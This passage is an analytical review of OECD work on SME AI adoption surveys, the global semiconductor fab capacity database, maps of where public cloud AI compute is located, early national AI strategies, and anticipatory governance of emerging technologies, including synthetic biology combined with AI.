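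The rate was much higher in another OECD survey, the 2026 D4SME survey of small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), in which 61% used at least one "AI enabled application", according to Entnerd's *OECD Study*. Three-quarters of these users were "AI novices" with simple tools for isolated tasks. The OECD gathered 2,018 responses from 12 countries in late 2025 and early 2026, according to Inc. Arabia's *A New OECD Report Finds AI Adoption Rising Among SMEs*. A firm where one employee drafts advertisements with a chatbot can truthfully report using an AI-enabled application, but might not describe itself as an AI user in an official survey. The samples also differ, so the gap between 17.5% and 61% does not measure growth.

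### Who has used the results

Government bodies, including Belgium's Federal Planning Bureau and Israel's economy ministry, contributed to the 2026 study. The study was part of a project funded by the EU's research programme.

Canada held the G7 presidency in 2025 and wanted a plan to speed up AI adoption by smaller firms. At its request, the OECD Secretariat wrote a discussion paper, *AI adoption by small and medium-sized enterprises*, which describes wide and lasting differences in AI use between smaller and large firms. It also groups the smaller adopters by how digital they are, how complex their uses of AI are and how widely they apply it. Calvino presented the results obtained with Fontanelli at the International Monetary Fund's Statistical Forum in 2024.

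Draca, Nathan and colleagues cite *A portrait of AI adopters across countries* in their 2024 study of skills and technology adoption in the United Kingdom. Business bodies such as the ICSB have mostly used the adoption rates. Eurochambres, the association of European chambers of commerce, published its own analysis, Colajanni's *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity*, in October 2026. It found a positive link between AI adoption and labour productivity, strongest for image recognition and process automation. The foreword warns that technology is not enough without skills, investment and organisational change.

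Calvino and Fontanelli found that firms using AI are more productive, but that most of this lead disappears once complementary assets are taken into account. Citations of the study can omit the second part of this finding. The OECD itself has cited it, along with other work, for the statement that AI enables businesses to "enhance productivity".

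## Chips, computing capacity and advice to governments

A firm that adopts AI usually runs it on somebody else's computers. When an accountant in Lisbon asks a chatbot a question, the answer may come from an American company's data centre in Ireland, which uses chips from a factory in Taiwan. An official who asks whether Portugal has enough computing power for AI could therefore mean the chip factory, the data centre or the accountant's access to it.

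The OECD's policy series maps chip factories, and its AI Papers map compute, the specialised hardware and services used to train and run AI systems. The OECD has no comparable measure of who gets to use that compute.

### How chips are made, and where

The chip papers serve the Semiconductor Informal Exchange Network, in which senior officials from 38 economies discuss weak points in the supply of chips. According to the OECD's *Speaking the same chip language* (2024), mapping dependencies and bottlenecks is one of the network's three lines of work. To do this, the officials first needed a common vocabulary, which the OECD published in 2024.

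*Mapping the semiconductor value chain* (No. 182, 2025) covers the firms, inputs and available data in each segment of the industry. An annex to the OECD's *Promoting the Development of the Semiconductor Ecosystem in Mexico*, which refers readers to No. 182 for detail, simplifies the chain to three steps: a company designs the circuit, a fabrication plant ("fab") builds it on a silicon wafer, and another plant assembles and tests the chips. No. 182 finds that a few regions supply many of the critical inputs and that dependence on trade is growing. It advises governments to diversify supply and share information about markets and policies.

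*The chip landscape* (No. 188, 2025), by Kleinhans and Jha, covers only wafer fabrication, the step that needs the most capital. It draws on the new OECD Semiconductor Production Database, which includes 1,433 fabs, of which 1,326 are in production, 53 under construction and 54 planned. Most records come from World Fab Watch, a commercial dataset from the industry association SEMI, as of the third quarter of 2025. The OECD added two datasets from the data firm TechInsights, dated September 2024 and summer 2023, and checked entries against company reports, interviews and news stories.

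Wafer fabrication capacity is the largest number of wafers that a fab can process in a month. Because wafers differ in size, the paper converts them to 8-inch equivalents. A 12-inch wafer has (12 ÷ 8)² = 2.25 times the area of an 8-inch one, so a fab that can process 200,000 of the larger wafers counts as 450,000.

In September 2025, China, Taiwan (Chinese Taipei in OECD publications), Korea, Japan and the United States had 87% of the capacity in production. The European Union, taken as one economy, would come sixth with about 2 million wafers a month. The ten largest companies had around half of the world's capacity. Kleinhans and Jha show that the ranking of economies changes with the type of chip.

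| Type of chip | Three largest economies (million wafers a month) |
|---|---|
| Power (controls electric current) | China 6.28, Taiwan 2.42, Japan 1.60 |
| Analog (handles signals such as sound) | China 3.64, Taiwan 2.09, United States 1.90 |
| Mature logic (20 nanometres and above) | China 4.23, Taiwan 2.48, Japan 1.24 |
| Advanced logic (below 20 nanometres) | Taiwan 1.55, United States 0.84, China 0.39 |
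| Commodity memory | Korea 4.58, China 2.37, Japan 2.21 |
| Specialty memory | Taiwan 1.18, China 0.92, United States 0.67 |

The rows overlap because a fab that can make both analog and power chips counts in full under each. China's six entries add up to almost 18 million, but Pranay Kotasthane (2025), an Indian technology-policy analyst describing the paper's chart, puts China's total at 12 to 13 million. The database also lacks a chip type for 375 fabs, nearly a third of the total excluding research and pilot lines.

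A second breakdown is by process node, a label in nanometres that roughly indicates how small a fab can make a chip's features. Almost 80% of Korea's capacity is between 6 and 22 nanometres, mainly because Samsung and SK Hynix make memory chips there. American capacity is spread over many nodes. Cutting-edge AI accelerators, the chips that do most of the calculation in AI data centres, are made at nodes below 6 nanometres. These nodes require extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints circuit patterns with light of very short wavelength.

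A chipmaker's business model also matters for AI. A foundry makes chips to other companies' designs, while an integrated device manufacturer makes its own. Some firms, including Intel and Samsung, do both. An AI company with its own chip design needs a foundry, so a country can have many fabs but little capacity that such a company can use. The 50 largest manufacturers have 82% of world capacity, and most of their foundry capacity is in China and Taiwan.

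Domestic companies own most of the capacity in each of the five leading economies. The share is 93% in China, according to a summary by Daniel Nenni on the industry forum SemiWiki. Foreign companies built most of the capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Austria and Ireland.

New investment is going mainly to economies that already have large chip industries. If firms carried out all their plans, American capacity would rise by 81%, and five companies would account for more than 90% of the increase. Taiwan would still lead in advanced logic, with about 2.0 million wafers a month against 1.5 million in the United States. China would add 0.81 million in mature logic, three times as much as Japan and Germany together. However, firms often do not carry out such plans. The chip maker ams-OSRAM began building in Kulim, Malaysia, in 2022 and scaled the project back in 2024.

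### Why one plant seldom replaces another

Kleinhans and Jha explain why spare chipmaking capacity abroad often could not make up for capacity lost to a fire or a blockade. If a company needs a second supplier for a power-management chip made on a 40-nanometre process, for example, another foundry's 40-nanometre line may be of little use because it has been optimised for radio chips.

The fabs that matter most for AI are the most specialised. Of the 48 fabs that can make advanced logic chips, 96% make nothing else, and more than 88% of the 79 commodity memory fabs make only commodity memory. Older kinds of production are more flexible, with only about a quarter of the 244 mature logic fabs and 27% of the 345 analog fabs limited to one type of chip.

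In the paper's conclusion, the OECD states that a fab optimised for analog or power chips cannot produce logic or memory chips. This is too sweeping, because many fabs in the database can make analog, power and mature logic chips. In the executive summary, the OECD more carefully limits the claim to "advanced logic or memory chips". Even this narrower claim fits commodity memory better than specialty memory, which mostly comes from mixed fabs.

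Flexible fabs make it harder to tell whether the world has too much capacity for mature chips, because a fab that can switch from logic to power chips may be surplus in one market and useful in another. The OECD plans to combine its capacity data with information on demand, which would help to answer this question.

The node figures are also less reliable than they look. SEMI records only one feature size per fab, often the smallest, so its data tend to overstate advanced capacity. Samsung's website lists eleven logic nodes for its foundry business, while SEMI lists five and TechInsights eight. Figures for China probably understate capacity, because firms there have little incentive to reveal it while other countries complain of a glut.

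### What wafer counts leave out about AI chips

Wafer capacity is a poor guide to the supply of AI chips, because it ignores both the size of a chip and the yield, the share of chips that work:

working chips = wafers × chips per wafer × yield

The database would count a 12-inch wafer the same way whether it was used to make AI chips or phone chips, even though the number of chips would differ. A 12-inch wafer has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres. In an invented example, an AI chip takes up 800 square millimetres and a phone chip takes up 100. Ignoring waste at the edges, the wafer has room for 88 AI chips or 706 phone chips. If 60% of the AI chips and 90% of the phone chips worked, it would yield about 53 AI chips or 635 phone chips.

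The database also does not show how fabs divide their most advanced capacity between AI accelerators, phone chips and other processors, and it does not cover packaging. Leading AI accelerators combine a processor with stacks of fast memory in one package, so a shortage of memory or packaging can hold up production even when a fab has spare wafers. Kleinhans and Jha acknowledge that comparing wafer capacity alone is "becoming increasingly inadequate".

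Kotasthane's main objection is to this limit. India appears in the paper only as the largest source of planned capacity outside the economies listed separately. The paper omits the new plants of CG Semi and of Micron at Sanand because they assemble, test and package chips. He thinks the omission hides real progress from governments that use such data to judge supply risks, though he cites no government that does so.

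Kleinhans and Jha say they left packaging out deliberately, and they describe plans to extend the database to it. The omission is therefore not an error, but a reader who treats the paper as a guide to the whole industry will underrate India, as well as Malaysia, which has long been a centre of chip assembly.

Kotasthane has a stronger case about Vedanta, an Indian company that the paper lists among those planning new capacity. Vedanta's joint venture with the electronics maker Foxconn collapsed in 2023. The paper does warn that plans may fail, but by September 2025 this one had been over for two years. One of the TechInsights datasets dates from summer 2023, which may explain the entry.

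His own comparison also needs correcting. He says the fab planned by Tata and the Taiwanese firm PSMC, with a capacity of 50,000 wafers a month, would equal about 1.2% of China's mature logic capacity. But the fab's capacity is in 12-inch wafers, and the Chinese figure is in 8-inch equivalents. In the same unit, the share is about 2.7%, which is still very small.

### Where AI compute is installed

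A chip may go from the factory to a data centre on another continent. AI Paper No. 49, *Measuring domestic public cloud compute availability for artificial intelligence* (2025), tracks where some of these chips go. Vili Lehdonvirta, Boxi Wu and Zoe Jay Hawkins wrote it with Celine Caira and Lucia Russo.

Governments, private companies and public cloud providers run AI compute. Lehdonvirta and colleagues count only the public cloud, which anyone can rent. According to the OECD's *The geography of AI compute*, small firms, universities and public agencies can use it, and providers publish what they offer.

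The researchers count cloud regions, which are areas where a provider runs one or more data centres. They cover nine providers that together receive over 70% of world spending on public cloud services. For each region, they check public websites and customer interfaces to see which types of AI chip a customer can rent there, then group the results by economy. They mainly distinguish chips that can train advanced models from chips suited only to running them.

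A smaller pilot in 2023 covered six providers and found 187 regions in 39 economies. OECD countries had 101 of these regions. Thirteen OECD countries had public cloud hardware suitable for training advanced AI, and four more had hardware suitable only for running it. The other 21 members had none.

OODA Loop's *From Cloud to Country*, a trade-press article, points out that the United States and China together have nearly half of all AI-ready cloud regions. This is a poor measure of their share of computing power, because each region counts once whether it has a few hundred AI chips or a hundred thousand.

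TIME reported the main omissions in an earlier count by the Oxford researchers. The count left out government-owned chips and chips that technology companies keep for their own use, and it covered only graphics processing units (GPUs), the most common type of AI chip. Leaving out companies' private chips is a serious gap, since a company that builds a data centre solely to train its own models adds nothing to its country's total.

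The OECD has since automated the method. According to the OECD's *AI compute* page, a program now queries seven providers' systems and records the chips on offer in each availability zone, a subdivision of a region. The OECD has yet to add Oracle, Huawei and CoreWeave. The new version includes some chips other than GPUs, such as Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium.

Each zone takes the tier of its best chip. The top tier runs from Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, to the far more powerful B300, so a country could replace all its hardware with newer models without changing its results. The chip list is also inconsistent, with Google's TPU v3 in both the top tier and a lower one. The percentages give each tier's share of a country's own zones, so they don't show how many zones it has. A country whose only zone has A100s scores 100%, while one with 40 such zones out of 80 scores 50%.

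### Who can use the compute

A researcher in a country without AI compute can often rent it abroad. The OECD gives three reasons why location still matters: nearby data centres respond faster, they may bring jobs and investment, and a government has legal authority over hardware on its territory. But a researcher who lives beside a large data centre may be unable to afford to use it or to get enough capacity, and a map of cloud regions doesn't show this because it omits prices and quotas. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that Google's AI platform has separate quotas for each region.

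Control is separate from location. In *AI Compute Sovereignty*, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025) ask how much AI compute is on a country's territory, which country's companies own the data centres, and which country's companies supply the chips. The Irish data centre in the opening example would count for Ireland on location and for the United States on ownership. If it used Nvidia chips, it would also count for the United States on supply, even though a Taiwanese factory made them.

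Other researchers have used both the count and the idea. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) uses the labels "Compute North" for countries equipped to develop AI, "Compute South" for those equipped mainly to run it, and "Compute Desert" for those equipped for neither. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025) cites the same line of work and examines 775 data centres outside the United States, which gives a more direct picture of the facilities than a list of cloud regions.

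AI Paper No. 49 builds on the OECD's *A blueprint for building national compute capacity for artificial intelligence* (2023), which advised governments to consider capacity, effectiveness and resilience. Capacity includes the availability and use of compute, and effectiveness includes access. The cloud count in Paper No. 49 covers only part of availability. The OECD intended the data for its OECD.AI Index, a measure of national AI capabilities that it published in February 2026.

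Treating a high count as a policy goal would be a mistake. The OECD warns against reading the results as a definitive measure of success, since a country may sensibly choose a public supercomputer, a deal with a cloud provider or shared facilities in its region.

### What the first AI strategies had in common

The policy series included advice to governments on AI before it had any of these maps. *Review of national policy initiatives in support of digital and AI-driven innovation* (No. 79; Paunov, Planes-Satorra and Ravelli, 2019) compared four national AI strategies and eight programmes that supported digital and AI innovation or its use in industry.

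Most of the twelve involved public researchers, companies and government, combined public with private money, and sought international co-operation on AI. The strategies included measures to strengthen research, help businesses adopt AI and develop standards for its ethical use. They also prioritised rules for sharing data, investment in infrastructure, and inclusive and sustainable growth. Research and innovation centres tried to work faster and more creatively by mixing disciplines, flattening hierarchies and giving staff more freedom.

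These descriptions are useful to an official drafting a strategy, but they do not show that the measures worked. The policies were new, and Paunov and colleagues chose them as examples to learn from. A centre might succeed because of its flat hierarchy, or because it has a large budget and a good university nearby. To separate these causes, an evaluator could compare applicants that narrowly won funding with those that narrowly missed it and follow both groups for several years. Without such evaluations, a government could not learn from No. 79 how much extra innovation a programme produced, whether firms would have invested anyway, or which of the twelve gave the best value.

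Governments' priorities have since shifted. The OECD's *How economic security is shaping science, technology and industrial policy* (2026) discusses AI and chips alongside critical minerals, data and research security, and considers the implications for both openness and resilience. Most of the cases Paunov and colleagues studied involved international co-operation, which is harder to sustain when a government regards its partners' chips and data centres as a risk.

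### Governing a technology before it is widespread

Regulators face an old difficulty with new technology. Early on they know too little about its effects to write good rules, and by the time they know more, companies and users may depend on it. No. 165, *Framework for Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies* (2024), proposes that governments start early and adjust as they learn. Ministers endorsed the framework, which the OECD summarises in No. 193 and which has five elements:

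- **Guiding values.** Governments decide which values the technology should respect and apply them throughout its development.
- **Strategic intelligence.** They use foresight and technology assessment to study where it may lead.
- **Stakeholder engagement.** They involve the people with an interest in it early, and keep doing so.
- **Agile regulation.** They use rules that can adapt as the technology changes.
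- **International co-operation.** They work with other countries, since products and research cross borders.

No. 176, *Agile mechanisms for responsible technology development* (2025), is about adaptable forms of governance. A common example is the regulatory sandbox, in which a company tests a product under supervision while the regulator relaxes some rules. No. 32 of the AI Papers, *Steering AI's future*, covers the framework's theme and was published the same year.

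The framework helps a ministry organise its work, but governments still have to make a political choice about how to balance its elements when they conflict. A government that consults widely, for example, will usually act more slowly, and rules that change often are harder for a small company to follow.

### AI in the biology laboratory

No. 187, the OECD's *Synthetic biology, AI and automation* (2025), applies the framework to synthetic biology, the redesign of living systems for a purpose, such as altering yeast to produce a drug. AI can speed up the work by proposing genetic designs. Robots can then build and test them, and the results help to improve the next designs. Language models may also help people with less training do more of this work.

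Wider access could help a small company develop a medicine, but it could also help someone make a harmful organism. The OECD gives policy options for biosafety (preventing accidents), biosecurity (preventing misuse), the supply of data and human oversight. It also recommends further analysis, including continued monitoring of the technology, because several of the issues are important and highly uncertain. That caution is reasonable, but it leaves a ministry mostly with options to examine rather than a programme to carry out.

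The OECD held a webinar on the paper on 27 May 2026. In the announcement, *A forward look at synthetic biology and AI convergence* (2026), it was still asking where to focus its future work in the field. The OECD had published No. 193, *Anticipatory governance for responsible innovation in synthetic biology* (2026), a few days earlier. That paper reviews what governments already do under each of the framework's five elements, and finds that they have begun to use the approach but apply it unevenly.

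Lawyers have been among the first outside readers. Bergeson and Hutton (2026), in *OECD Will Hold Webinar on Policy Paper on Synthetic Biology*, announced the webinar on a law firm's website, and The National Law Review described No. 193. Both mainly repeat the OECD's own description, so they show that the papers have drawn attention, but not yet that the rules for laboratories have changed.
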